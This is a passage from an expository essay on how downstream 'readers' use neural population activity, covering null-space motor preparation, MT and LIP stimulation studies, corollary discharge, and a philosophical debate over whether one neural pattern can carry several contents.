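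This study estimated the potent dimensions with a statistical fit, so they have the same weakness as the communication subspaces between visual areas. A stable fit is consistent with connections that have not changed, but does not prove that they are unchanged.

Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, also found that preparatory activity changes with learning. Their monkeys learned to reach while a force field acted on the hand, which required new muscle forces in some directions but not others. The changes in preparatory activity tracked what the monkeys had learned. They appeared before the hand moved, in a subspace that predicted the hand's forces, so they concerned the upcoming movement.

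### A reader with known weights

In all these experiments, the reader's weights are uncertain, so it is also uncertain which activity is null. A brain-computer interface removes this problem because its cursor responds only to the recorded neurons. Unrecorded cells and unknown spinal circuits cannot affect it directly.

Hennig and colleagues used this advantage to study how activity behaves in null dimensions. In their experiment, two dimensions of M1 activity moved a cursor and eight did not. In each session, a monkey used one set of weights for 200 to 400 trials, moving the cursor to one of eight targets on each trial. The researchers then abruptly changed the weights, which changed which dimensions were potent and which were null, and gave the monkey another 400 to 600 trials to learn the new set.

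The researchers tested six hypotheses about null activity under the second set of weights. The predictions from each hypothesis could use the potent activity under those weights and all the activity under the first set. For each direction of cursor movement, they compared the predicted distribution of activity in each null dimension with the real one. An error of 0% means a perfect match and 100% means no overlap.

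| Hypothesis, from Hennig and colleagues | What it assumes about null activity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal firing | The neurons fire as few spikes as the cursor movement allows | 73.2% |
| Uncontrolled, uniform | Every value within the neurons' range is equally likely | 56.6% |
| Minimal deviation | Activity stays as close as possible to one baseline pattern | 30.9% |
| Uncontrolled, empirical | Values occur as often as under the first weights, regardless of potent activity | 23.8% |
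| Persistent strategy | The monkey reuses its old pattern for each direction and corrects only the potent part | 17.4% |
| Fixed distribution | Null activity depends on potent activity just as it did under the first weights | 13.4% |

The last hypothesis was the most accurate in 41 of 42 sessions. With the amount of data available, even a correct hypothesis would have had an error of about 6.7%.

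When a dimension of neural activity changed from potent to null, meaning that it no longer affected the cursor, its variance fell slightly. This was a much smaller change than either of the two minimal hypotheses predicted. If the brain uses as few spikes as it can, activity in that dimension should have shrunk. It should have become more variable if the brain controls only the activity that affects the cursor.

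Suppose a potent value of 10 usually occurs with a null value near 5, and a potent value of 20 with a null value near 15. The null value doesn't affect the cursor, so the monkey could in principle combine a potent value of 10 with a null value of 15. But if the network rarely produces that combination, a second reader that uses the null dimension will rarely receive 15 while the first receives 10. Hennig and colleagues point out that such coupling might also make it harder to plan the next movement without affecting the current one.

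This limits Kaufman and colleagues' proposal without contradicting it. Null activity can still change without moving the muscles, but it may not be able to change in every way that would be useful. The limits could loosen with practice. The monkeys used each new set of weights for only an hour or two, and Hennig and colleagues suggest that weeks of training might give different results. They predicted how often each level of null activity would occur, but did not try to predict the level from moment to moment.

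The experimenter knows the weights exactly, but the monkey has to learn them and may get them slightly wrong. The researchers therefore ran the analysis using their estimate of which dimensions the monkey was treating as potent, then repeated it with the real weights. The results were similar.

Experimenters can sometimes measure a natural reader's response to individual neurons. In *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum*, Fakharian, Shoup and colleagues studied several Purkinje cells, the output cells of the cerebellar cortex. They measured how far and in which direction a spike in each cell moved a marmoset's eyes. When two cells each fired a spike, the eyes moved by the sum of the two displacements. Across the population, the parts of these displacements at right angles to the intended movement cancelled out.

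For example, if one spike would move the eyes two units right and one up, and another would move them two right and one down, the vertical parts cancel and both together move the eyes four units right. Starting from what the cells' spikes do to the eyes tests cancellation more directly than fitting a relation between cortex and muscle. However, these cells are in a different part of the brain and their spikes contribute to an ongoing movement, so the result does not show that M1 keeps the arm still in the same way.

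### Does anything read null activity?

Calling a dimension null says only that one reader does not respond to it. It may have another reader, or it may have none.

The brain-computer interface provides an unusually clear case of the first possibility. In the experiment by Hennig and colleagues, monkeys used neural activity to move a cursor while their arms stayed still. At least under those conditions, the activity was null for the arm but potent for the cursor, although the same neurons supplied both readers. This shows that null activity can carry a usable signal, but because the experimenters built the second reader, it does not show that the brain contains one of the same kind.

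During ordinary reaching, the most plausible reader of preparatory activity is motor cortex itself. Its neurons connect to one another, so its activity at one moment influences its activity at the next. Elsayed and colleagues found that preparatory and movement activity are closely related, as we would expect if motor cortex reads its own preparatory activity. The 2024 review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* describes null activity as essential to the overall computation even though it does not directly drive the muscles.

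As with the visual areas, prediction alone cannot establish this link, because another area could drive both the preparatory and movement activity. An experimenter could test the link by disturbing activity in only the preparatory dimensions and seeing whether the later movement activity changed as expected.

Some null activity may have no reader. It could be a side effect of potent activity in a network whose dimensions are coupled, meaning they cannot vary independently. The finding that null activity followed potent activity fits this explanation. But it would also fit a network that uses the null activity internally, so the coupling does not show whether the activity is useful.

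### Different cells for different targets

Motor cortex could also use different cells to send different signals to different places. Its output neurons fall into two broad classes. Pyramidal tract neurons send axons to the brainstem and spinal cord, while intratelencephalic neurons send them to other parts of the cortex and to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps control movement.

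In *Motor cortical output for skilled forelimb movement is selectively distributed*, Park, Phillips and colleagues (2022) compared classes of motor cortex neurons in mice. They recorded across all the cortical layers and altered the activity of particular classes while the mice moved a joystick or reached for and grasped an object. Neurons projecting to the striatum mainly represented the movement's amplitude, while those projecting to the pons, in the brainstem, mainly represented its direction.

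Separate cell classes give two readers different signals without requiring the readers to weight the same cells differently. An intratelencephalic neuron has no axon to the spinal cord, so it can fire during preparation without another cell having to cancel its spikes. An analysis that pools both classes might describe this activity as lying in a null dimension, when the neuron never sends it to the muscles.

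The separation may not be complete, since Park and colleagues found a difference in emphasis. *Movement-specific signaling is differentially distributed across motor cortex* reports that, in studies of rodents making a single action, more than 70% of the projection neurons in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex, changed their firing with movement. Knowing a cell's target therefore narrows down the signals it carries, but not to a single one.

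Cells with different targets can also be close neighbours, and one cell can have several targets. *Developmental molecular signatures define de novo cortico-brainstem circuit for skilled forelimb movement* notes that neurons projecting directly to the brainstem are mixed in with neurons projecting to the spinal cord. The spinal-projecting neurons also send branches to the brainstem, so the two targets receive some of the same spikes. The study used a genetic marker to silence some of the direct brainstem neurons separately, which helps to show what each pathway contributes.

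The monkey recordings do not rule out an explanation based on cell classes. Elsayed and colleagues showed that few neurons were active only in preparation or only in movement, but they did not know where each neuron projected. Each class could be active in both periods and still send a different signal. An experimenter could test the two explanations by recording only neurons that project to the spinal cord. Large preparatory changes that cancelled out would support the null-space account, whereas if these neurons barely changed while others did, differences between cell classes would explain more.

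### Rival accounts of the silence

The path from cortex to muscle may become less responsive during preparation. Researchers can test this in people with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse over the scalp activates M1 and makes a muscle twitch. A smaller twitch suggests a less excitable path. *Premovement Suppression of Corticospinal Excitability Is Modulated by Reaction Time Task Requirements* describes a drop in excitability shortly before movement that varies with the task's reaction time requirements.

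If a gate below the cortex blocked all of its output, motor cortex could change its activity in any dimension without moving the muscles, and the changes would not need to cancel. Evidence that they do cancel is therefore evidence against a complete gate, but a partial gate could still block whatever fails to cancel. The size of the twitch reflects the excitability of the whole path, including M1's own output cells, so it cannot by itself show where the suppression occurs.

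*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* presents a computer model that suggests why a partial gate might be useful. The model describes how motor cortex could quickly reach the right starting activity. In its basic version, activity ends up in the null dimensions but strays outside them early in preparation, which would make the hand drift unless something else held it still. Adding a penalty for premature movement and using feedback to correct the activity continuously could prevent this. Sending a fixed input to the cortex did not keep the unwanted activity under control.

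Cortical output might not affect the eyes until there is a moving target to follow. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied the part of a monkey's frontal cortex that helps the eyes track a moving target. They propose that its output sets the gain of the response to visual motion, the factor by which the brain multiplies the motion signal. If the gain doubles while the target is still, the eyes do not move, because the motion signal is zero and doubling it still gives zero. Once the target moves, the eyes follow it more strongly.

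Darlington and Lisberger also found that preparatory changes in firing rate predicted the eye movement, and argue that this counts against the null-space account for this area. Prediction alone does not rule out that account, because null activity that sets up a movement would also predict it. But the gain account explains why the eyes stay still during preparation without requiring the neurons' effects to cancel out. It applies less easily to a reach towards a stationary target, where there is no motion signal for the gain to multiply.

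Some of the activity before movement may be a response to sensations from the limb rather than preparation. *Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex* tested this by recording the membrane voltage of 44 M1 neurons in mice. Muscles begin to contract slightly before a limb visibly moves, and the resulting signals could reach M1 early enough to be mistaken for preparation. The paper presents this explanation as compatible with the null-space account, and the two may apply to different moments. Early muscle activity could explain changes just before a movement, but it is less likely to explain activity that depends on the target's direction hundreds of milliseconds earlier, when muscle activity in Elsayed and colleagues' monkeys had hardly changed.

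## Do two readers ever use the same signal for different purposes?

Most of the readers described so far receive different signals. In a stricter case, two readers receive the same component and use it for different purposes. Showing that one disturbance affects both readers is not enough to establish such a case.

If two readers share a signal, every disturbance of the activity pattern changes their inputs in the same proportion, as with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) on two neurons. Readers with weights (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) don't share a signal, because an extra spike from the second neuron raises one input by 1 and the other by only 0.5. An extra spike from the first neuron would not reveal this difference, since it raises both inputs by 1. An experimenter therefore has to disturb the pattern in several ways and measure both readers each time.

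The two readers must also receive the signal separately. If one passed it to the other, their responses would change together even though only one read the original pattern.

### Two eye movements guided by area MT

When a moving target appears away from the centre of its gaze, a monkey follows it with two kinds of eye movement. A saccade, a rapid jump, brings the eyes to the target, and smooth pursuit then keeps them on it. Both depend on the target's velocity. If the target moves right at 10 degrees a second, and the eyes land 0.2 seconds after the brain last registered its position, the saccade must aim 2 degrees to the right of that position, and pursuit must then turn the eyes at 10 degrees a second.

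Groh, Born and Newsome (1997), in *How Is a Sensory Map Read Out*, studied how the brain reads this velocity from MT for both movements. MT neurons that prefer the same direction of motion lie together in columns, so microstimulation, a weak electric current applied at one site, excites cells that mostly signal one direction. An earlier conference abstract, *A comparison of the effects of microstimulation in area MT on saccades* (Groh, Born and Newsome, 1996), outlines the method. In two monkeys, the researchers applied the current from the moment a target appeared until the saccade began. The target moved in the site's preferred direction, moved in the opposite direction or stayed still. They measured where the saccade landed and how fast the eyes moved during the first 60 milliseconds of pursuit after the saccade.

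The current seemed to add a second velocity signal, which a reader could combine with the real one in different ways. If the target moves right at 10 degrees a second and the current signals upward motion at the same speed, a reader that averages the two gets 5 degrees a second right and 5 up, while one that sums them gets 10 right and 10 up.

| Effect of the current, from Groh and colleagues | Pursuit (122 experiments) | Saccades (122 experiments) |
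|---|---|---|
| Consistent with averaging | 55 | 70 |
| Consistent with summing | 6 | 2 |
| Apparent impairment of motion processing | 47 | 41 |
| No effect | 14 | 9 |

Where the current acted like a second velocity signal, both readers nearly always averaged the two signals. But two readers can follow the same rule while using different components. In the 1996 abstract, the current altered pursuit in 71 of 123 experiments, saccades in 78 and both in 50. If the two effects were unrelated, we would expect both in about 45 experiments, which is close to the 50 observed. Knowing that a site affected one movement therefore does little to predict whether it affected the other.

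The sizes of the effects were also only weakly correlated. Groh and colleagues concluded at the time that the pathways from MT to the two systems overlap somewhat but are surprisingly separate. In the full paper, they emphasized the similarities more, describing the two effects as usually similar within an experiment, with occasional striking exceptions. Measurement noise may explain some of the mismatches, since a current that affected both movements might produce a statistically significant change in only one. Repeated tests at the same sites could show which differences persist.

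Saccades and pursuit may not be fully separate readers either. In *Serial linkage of target selection for orienting and tracking eye movements*, Gardner and Lisberger found strong evidence that making a saccade to one of two moving spots automatically selects that spot for pursuit. Groh and colleagues measured pursuit just after a saccade, so the saccade could have influenced it. However, Gardner and Lisberger's finding concerns which target the eyes follow, and the pursuit system could still get the target's velocity directly from MT.

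Pursuit may itself involve several readers. In *A sensory-motor decoder that transforms neural responses in extrastriate area MT*, Behling and Lisberger (2023) describe pursuit as using several parallel components and neural pathways to turn MT activity into movement. In *Instructive signals for motor learning from visual cortical area MT*, Carey, Medina and Lisberger (2005) found that stimulating MT can also teach a monkey to change its later smooth eye movements.

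The saccade and pursuit systems therefore seem to use the same information, the target's velocity, for different purposes. The stimulation results suggest that they draw on overlapping activity in MT, but not that they use exactly the same component of it.

### Direction and depth at the same sites

Most MT neurons respond both to the direction of motion and to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) studied how monkeys use these neurons to judge direction. Three monkeys watched a patch of dots for one second. Some of the dots moved together while the rest appeared at random positions, and the monkeys reported the direction of motion by looking at one of two targets. The researchers stimulated MT on half of the trials,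 at 102 sites, all strongly selective for direction. They presented the dots at or near each site's preferred depth.

At one site with weak depth selectivity, the current biased the monkey's choices as much as adding 38.7 percentage points to the share of dots moving in the site's preferred direction would have. At a strongly depth-selective site in the same monkey, it had no significant effect. Across sites, the correlation between depth selectivity and the size of the bias was −0.69 in this monkey and −0.52 in a second. The third monkey showed no correlation (−0.025).

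When the second monkey later learned to judge depth, the pattern reversed. Stimulating strongly depth-selective sites affected its depth judgements, while stimulating weakly selective sites had little or no effect. Its judgements of direction and depth therefore relied mostly on different groups of neurons, much as different cell classes in motor cortex send signals to different targets.

Depth-selective sites can clearly influence behaviour, so a local property that makes current ineffective there can't explain the result. The two kinds of site might send axons to different targets, but then the third monkey's connections would have to differ from the others'. DeAngelis and Newsome prefer a third explanation, that each monkey learned its own strategy during training. Relying on sites that respond at every depth is simple, because the same sites remain useful when the depth changes. The third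 monkey also used the depth-selective sites and performed better, judging direction when about 16% of the dots moved together, whereas the other two needed 21.5% and 22.8%.

The third monkey was also in a separate study in which stimulating depth-selective sites altered judgements of depth. Its direction and depth readers may therefore have used some of the same neurons, but they could still have used different components of those neurons' activity. For example, four sites might prefer rightward motion nearby, rightward motion far away, leftward motion nearby and leftward motion far away. A reader could judge direction with the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), and another could judge depth with (−1, 1, −1, 1). Stimulating the second site raises both sums by 1, but stimulating the first raises the direction sum and lowers the depth sum. The two sets of weights are orthogonal even though every site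 affects both readers.

A third reader could apply the weights (−1, 1, 1, −1) to the same four sites to detect combinations of direction and depth. These combinations matter for seeing a transparent rotating cylinder, whose front and back surfaces move in opposite directions. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* reports a strong causal link between MT activity and the perception of objects defined by motion and depth together.

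DeAngelis and Newsome also found that a site's influence on direction judgements could change with the depth of the dots. At one site, the current had an effect equivalent to 17% of the dots when they appeared at the preferred depth. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved the dots to another depth and returned when they moved them back. A fixed weighted sum of MT activity cannot explain this change. Across 65 sites, the current's effect tended to depend more on dot depth at sites where the neurons were more selective for depth, but the correlation was only 0.37.

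Readers are hard to compare across tasks. If a site affects direction but not depth, it might feed only one reader, or the monkey might have changed its strategy between the two tasks. Groh and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring saccades and pursuit on the same trials. For direction and depth, the evidence favours readers that take different contents from different components, but it does not show how much of the separation comes from fixed connections and how much from strategy.

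### A map of priorities in the parietal cortex

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is part of the posterior parietal cortex. Its neurons respond to objects in particular parts of the visual field and also become active before saccades. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this activity represents attention or an intention to move the eyes.

Bisley and Goldberg (2010), in *Attention, Intention, and Priority in the Parietal Lobe*, propose that LIP contains a priority map rather than a representation of attention or intention. Activity for each location in the map reflects how important that location is for behaviour. A flash can raise activity at its location because it is conspicuous, and a familiar object can do so because the monkey expects a reward for finding it. Eye-movement circuits use the map's peak to choose where to look, and visual circuits use it to direct attention.

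Experiments show that activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) depends on more than what falls on the retina. In one, a saccade brought an object into a neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field the neuron responds to. The neuron responded strongly if the object had recently flashed, but much less if it had been there all along. In another, monkeys searching for a target learned with practice to give low priority to a conspicuous bright green distractor. LIP responded to the green object at least as strongly as to ordinary distractors on days when more than 5% of first saccades went to it, and always less strongly on days when fewer than 2% did.

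Bisley and Goldberg describe work in which Ipata and colleagues separated LIP responses during search into three parts. The first was a visual response, the same for targets and distractors during roughly the first 70 milliseconds. The second depended on whether the monkey was about to look at the object, and the third on whether the object was the target. Adding the three parts, after scaling the third, almost perfectly reproduced the response when all of them were present.

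A reader that receives only the total can't distinguish between different reasons for a location's high priority. If the visual response is 10, adding 5 for a planned saccade gives the same total as adding 5 because the location contains the search target. But neurons may combine the visual, saccade and target components in different proportions, and a reader that weighted those neurons suitably could separate them. The eye-movement and visual systems could then use different components of LIP activity, rather than both using overall priority.

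The rival account gives more weight to planning. *Intention-related activity in the posterior parietal cortex* reviews evidence that much of LIP's activity relates to planned saccades, while a nearby region's activity relates to planned reaches. Activity changed strongly when the movement plan changed but the focus of attention did not, which counts against the idea that LIP represents only attention. The finding is less of a problem for the priority map, because Bisley and Goldberg say the map combines saccade plans with other signals.

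*Thinking in spatial terms* points out that attention and intention are hard to separate in these experiments because targets often appear suddenly and attract attention. Planning a movement and attending to its target may also be linked. In *Coding of attention across the human intraparietal sulcus*, Connolly, Kentridge and Cavina-Pratesi (2015) combined established attention and intention tasks in one fMRI experiment and found different responses in distinct parts of the human parietal cortex. This suggests that the two functions are partly separate, but fMRI cannot show whether individual neurons serve both. *The distinct role of human PIT in attention control* treats the location of the priority map as another important open question.

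If Bisley and Goldberg are right, LIP is a good example of two readers using the same signal for different purposes. The visual system and the eye-movement system both use the location of the peak in LIP activity, but the eye-movement system also needs some signal about when to act, because attention can shift while the eyes stay still. *Coding of spatial attention priorities and object features* notes that attention signals from LIP affect responses in MT, which is some evidence that the visual system reads LIP.

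A stronger test would shift the peak by stimulating LIP at many sites, then measure where the monkey looks and where it best detects a faint change. If both followed the new peak, that would support a shared component. The monkey would need to keep its eyes still on some trials, because planning a saccade might itself shift attention.

### Copies of motor commands

When the brain sends a motor command to move the eyes, it also sends a copy, called a corollary discharge, to areas that process sensory information. Because this copy signals that the eyes are about to move, the brain can use it to distinguish the resulting shift of the image on the retina from movement in the world.

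Sommer and Wurtz (2002), in *A pathway in primate brain for internal monitoring of movements*, studied a pathway in macaques that could carry such a copy. It runs from the superior colliculus, which helps generate saccades, through the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus to the frontal eye field, an area of the frontal cortex involved in vision and eye movements. According to their later review, *Brain Circuits for the Internal Monitoring of Movements* (Sommer and Wurtz, 2008), about three quarters of the thalamic relay neurons they identified became more active just before a saccade. Most of these neurons responded most strongly before saccades of a particular size and direction.

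A command and its copy should look the same, so recordings alone can't distinguish them. Sommer and Wurtz therefore injected a drug into the thalamus to silence the relay neurons. The monkeys still made single saccades with normal speed and accuracy, so they didn't need the pathway to produce the movement. But they had difficulty making two saccades in a row.

In the two-saccade task, two targets flash and disappear before the eyes move. If the first is 10 degrees to the right of the starting point and the second is 10 degrees above the first, the correct second saccade goes straight up. Without any information about the first saccade, the monkey would use the second target's position relative to the starting point, make a saccade 10 degrees right and 10 up, and miss the target by 10 degrees. The task takes place in darkness, so the monkey can't correct the error by looking.

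Silencing the relay neurons shifted the second saccade by 19% of the error that a complete loss of the copy would cause, or 1.9 degrees in this example. The shift occurred only when the first saccade went towards the side opposite the silenced thalamus, which is the side these neurons represent. The monkeys also compensated for only 39% of the small variations in where the first saccade landed, compared with 97% normally. The effects may have been partial because the drug didn't silence the whole pathway, or because other pathways carry copies too.

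The stimulation experiments described in the 2008 review come closer to testing for a shared component. Researchers used an electrical current to displace a monkey's eyes just as it was preparing to look at a target. When they stimulated the superior colliculus, the monkey fully compensated for the displacement with its next saccade, even after surgeons had cut the nerves that carry sensation from the eye muscles. When they stimulated the motor neurons that drive those muscles, the eyes moved but the monkey did not compensate. Sommer and Wurtz infer that stimulating the colliculus produced both a command and a copy of it, while stimulating the motor neurons bypassed the source of the copy.

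Full compensation means that the movement and the information about it matched in size and direction, as we would expect if both readers used the same signal. But the current would have excited many cells near the electrode, and some might send commands to the brainstem while their neighbours send copies to the thalamus. *Ascending and descending motor pathways converge in the centrolateral nucleus* notes that some of the colliculus's output cells have axons that branch to both places, which makes sharing plausible. It remains uncertain whether these include the cells that supply the pathway to the frontal eye field. That pathway also carries visual signals, as *Thalamic mediodorsal nucleus and its participation in spatial working memory processes* points out, so the frontal eye field receives more than a copy of the command.

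The copy of the motor command also seems to affect vision. LIP neurons normally respond about 70 milliseconds after a stimulus enters their receptive field. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes an experiment in which they responded 80 milliseconds before a saccade that would bring the stimulus into that field. Neurons in the frontal eye field show a similar anticipatory shift. Blocking the pathway through the thalamus reduces this shift and makes perception less stable across saccades, according to *Perisaccadic Remapping and Rescaling of Visual Responses in Macaque Superior Colliculus*.

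Of the four cases, the copied command is the best evidence that two readers use the same signal for different purposes. The signal specifies the same movement for both, so we could say it has one content, but the readers depend on it in different ways. If something held the eyes still, the command would fail to produce the movement, and the frontal eye field would receive false information that the eyes were about to move.

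## Does a pattern with several readers have several contents?

If the brainstem and the frontal eye field both receive the command for an eye movement, the command may have one content with two uses, or it may have two contents, an instruction for the brainstem and a prediction for the frontal eye field. Choosing between these descriptions requires a view about what gives a neural signal its content.

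Hacohen and Vishne argue that the answer depends partly on the interests of researchers. They reject the view that neural representations have original content, meaning content they have in themselves, independently of anyone's interests. A car's fuel gauge lacks original content because it represents the amount of fuel only thanks to the people who make and use it. Many philosophers think thoughts do have original content, and naturalistic theories try to explain it in terms of causes, biological functions or natural selection. Hacohen and Vishne leave thoughts aside and consider only the representations that neuroscientists refer to.

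### From several contents to the researcher's choice

The argument starts from the claim that neuroscientists assign several contents to one neural state. In the two-neuron example, firing rates of 5 and 3 represent both an X of 8 and a Y of 2. Hacohen and Vishne expect such cases to become the norm as more researchers study populations instead of single neurons.

They then claim that representation is exclusive, so that to represent X is to represent only X. They compare it to legal marriage, which most countries limit to one spouse at a time, and contrast it with friendship, which has no such limit. Part of their argument is that if a neuron's firing represents red, then firing when nothing red is present is a mistake, whatever else may be there. They also consider a state that represents "red or moving left". When the stimulus is green and moving left, this state is correct but a state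 that represents red would be wrong, so the two contents must differ.

If representation is exclusive, one state can have two contents only if it has each relative to something different. A person could be married to X under one country's law and to Y under another's. The drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck represents one animal to a given viewer at one moment and the other animal at a different moment. A neural state might have different contents relative to different biological functions or to its effects on different downstream areas.

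A naturalist might accept all of this, since functions and effects are natural facts. Hacohen and Vishne object that each content depends on considering one factor without the other. In the marriage example, the person couldn't remain married to both X and Y if the two countries merged. They argue that both functions occur together in nature, with no natural basis for singling one out. Tracing each function to its own history of natural selection doesn't help, because the same problem then arises for the two histories.

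However, a researcher can single out one factor by studying motion in one analysis and colour in the next. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the researcher's focus helps to determine the content. They call this role modest, because the researcher does not invent the factors, but they think it is enough to rule out original content. They extend the conclusion to neural states with only one content because they think neuroscience should have a single notion of representation.

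### Motion and colour in the prefrontal cortex

Their main example is Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, in which two macaques judged either the colour or the motion of the same stimuli. Each stimulus was a set of red and green dots shown for 750 milliseconds. Some dots moved together to the left or right, while the rest jumped to random positions. The researchers independently varied the share of dots that moved together and the balance of red and green. A cue on the screen indicated which feature to judge, and after a delay the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets.

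Single neurons responded to a mix of motion, colour and the monkey's choice, but across the population each variable had its own axis, roughly orthogonal to the others. When the researchers grouped the trials by motion, activity along one axis followed the direction and strength of the motion, and when they regrouped the same trials by colour, activity along another axis followed the colour. Hacohen and Vishne take this as evidence that a single neural state represented both features at once.

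The plotted responses are averages over many correct trials, which makes this conclusion less secure. A population that carried both signals on every trial could produce the same averages as one that carried motion on some trials and colour on others. The feature the monkeys were meant to ignore still had a small influence on their choices, but this doesn't show that the population carried both signals at the same moment.

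In the original analysis, the motion and colour signals grew along their axes and then shrank before the dots disappeared. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, analysed the recordings with a new method for finding the relevant dimensions. They found that the signals had rotated into other dimensions, so the information was still available even though the signals shrank along the original axes. They also found that these dimensions came from a single, broadly tuned population of neurons rather than from separate groups of cells.

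Separate axes for motion and colour would suit two readers but don't show that there are two. Mante and colleagues propose that the same prefrontal circuit selects the relevant feature and accumulates evidence about it. If they are right, the main reader of both signals is the circuit itself, so this is an example of one reader with two signals.

The recordings don't show how the circuit uses the signals either. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted models to prefrontal responses and found two that performed equally well. Context changed how activity within the circuit developed over time in one model, and subtly changed the circuit's inputs in the other. The same decodable signals are therefore compatible with different readouts.

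Even a large change in the inputs may not affect the decision. According to *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, only the part of the change along a particular direction matters, and this direction depends on the circuit's dynamics. The rest is output-null for the decision, although a decoder could still detect it.

### Content relative to a reader

Hacohen and Vishne assume that a pattern can have a content relative to one factor only if someone sets the other factor aside. This is doubtful. Lyon is south of Paris and north of Marseille, and nobody has to ignore Marseille for Lyon to be south of Paris. We choose which city to mention when we describe Lyon's location, but our choice doesn't affect where Lyon is.

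Representation could work the same way if it relates a signal, a reader and a content. A signal could then represent X for reader A and Y for reader B, and both facts would hold whether or not anyone was studying either reader. In the marriage example, a person married in two countries remains married under each country's law, even when we describe both marriages in one sentence. This would be in doubt only if the countries merged and a new legal system replaced the old ones. Describing two readers together does not merge them into a new reader.

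This reply conflicts with part of Hacohen and Vishne's definition of original content, which requires content to be both intrinsic to the vehicle and independent of outside interests. Content that is relative to a reader is not intrinsic to the vehicle, but it can still be independent of what researchers want to know. Most naturalistic theories can give up intrinsic content without losing much, because they already appeal to something beyond the vehicle, such as its history, its effects or its surroundings.

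Ruth Millikan's theory, often called consumer semantics, is the best-known account in which the reader helps determine the content. Suppose a signal in a frog's brain makes the frog snap at a small dark moving object. Snapping feeds the frog only if the object is food, so on such a theory the signal might represent food, even if the frog's eye responds to anything small, dark and moving.

Nicholas Shea's theory also ties content to what a system does, but readers play a smaller role in it. As Burnston explains in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Shea rejects the idea that a signal's content depends on its readers. On his view, a signal represents something if its relation to the environment helps the system perform a task function. A task function is roughly a beneficial outcome that the system reliably produces because of natural selection, learning or design.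 A second reader would therefore not automatically add a second content. For example, if two targets of a visual area both used its activity to track the same object, that activity might have only one content.

The two theories could also give different answers about the copied eye-movement command. On a consumer theory, the signal has two contents, because the brainstem's response succeeds if the eyes reach the right place, while the frontal eye field's succeeds if it correctly anticipates the movement. On Shea's theory, both responses might depend on the same relation between the signal and the movement, so one content could be enough. On either theory, the number of contents doesn't depend on a researcher's decision.

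A researcher's interests might still affect what counts as a reader. We could treat V2 as one reader of V1, or each V2 neuron as a separate reader. This choice does not matter much if we are asking what each cell receives, because the connections are the same however we group the cells. It matters more for a reader such as "the pursuit system", which neuroscientists identify partly by what it is for. A single reader can also use a signal for two purposes, so we cannot reliably count contents by counting readers. Pragmatists, who think that researchers' aims help to fix content, have a better case here than when they claim that nature cannot single out one factor.

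### Which part of the pattern is the vehicle?

Another reply is that the example involves two vehicles with one content each. Hacohen and Vishne say that the vehicle must be the whole population, because neither neuron alone determines X or Y. But a fact can depend on every neuron without being the population's entire state. If a football match ends 5–3, the total is 8 goals and the margin is 2. We need both scores to work out either number, yet the total and the margin are different facts about the match. Similarly, the vehicle for X could be the sum of the two rates and the vehicle for Y could be the difference, in which case exclusivity causes no problem.

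Errors support this way of dividing the pattern. Suppose the rates are 5 and 3, X is 8, and Y is 4. The sum of the rates matches X, but their difference, 2, does not match Y. If the whole pattern is the vehicle, we have to call it both correct and incorrect. We avoid this by treating the sum and the difference as separate vehicles.

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that when neurons respond to a mixture of features, different aspects of the population's response may represent different features.

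Hacohen and Vishne could reply that a pattern has endlessly many components. With rates of 5 and 3, for example, the first rate plus twice the second is 11, and twice the first minus the second is 7. If the sum and the difference are vehicles only because a researcher noticed that they match X and Y, then what counts as a vehicle again depends on the researcher's interests. A better reason to pick them out would be that downstream cells read them. If one cell adds the rates and another subtracts them, while no cell computes the other combinations, then the sum and the difference affect what happens next in a way that the others do not. In the prefrontal example, nobody has shown which components the circuit or its targets use, so we can't yet give this reason.

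Burnston instead uses population recordings to argue against what he calls algorithmic homuncularism, the view that separate parts of the brain carry separate contents and that causal links between them carry out the steps of an algorithm. In the task with coloured dots, one group of cells might represent motion, another colour and another the cue, with connections between the groups selecting the relevant feature. Burnston attributes this view to Shea and thinks that mixed responses count against it, because when most cells respond to several variables, there is no separate part for each content and no causal link between parts for each step.

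Burnston still thinks vehicles are real, and he proposes to identify them by the distinguishable effects that different task variables have on the whole population's activity. This fits well with treating components as vehicles, since components can be distinct without occupying different places. But his criterion concerns how the task affects the pattern, not how the pattern affects a reader, so it might also pick out a component that nothing uses. His argument also applies less well to areas where cells do divide by target, as some output cells of the motor cortex seem to.

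In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace questions whether researchers can identify vehicles precisely enough to show that they are real. Even for one neuron, the vehicle might be a single spike, a train of spikes or the firing rate compared with its usual level. No two patterns of activity are exactly alike, so researchers average or smooth them before deciding that the same pattern has occurred twice. Mace considers this good scientific practice but denies that it shows that vehicles are real.

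The rotating signals in the prefrontal cortex are a good test of this worry, because it is unclear whether a motion signal that moves from one axis to another is still the same vehicle. If we call it the same vehicle because activity along both axes carries information about motion, we are using the content to identify the vehicle, and can't also use the vehicle to explain why there is only one content. A reader that followed the signal from one axis to the other would give us an independent reason to treat it as one vehicle.

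### Can one vehicle have two contents?

Treating each component of a pattern as a separate vehicle does not help when two readers share a component. In that case, the claim that a vehicle has only one content needs examining. Some pocket barometers have one needle and two scales, one for air pressure and one for altitude. When a storm approaches, the air pressure falls and the needle moves. The pressure reading is then correct, but the altitude reading is wrong because the barometer has not gone uphill.

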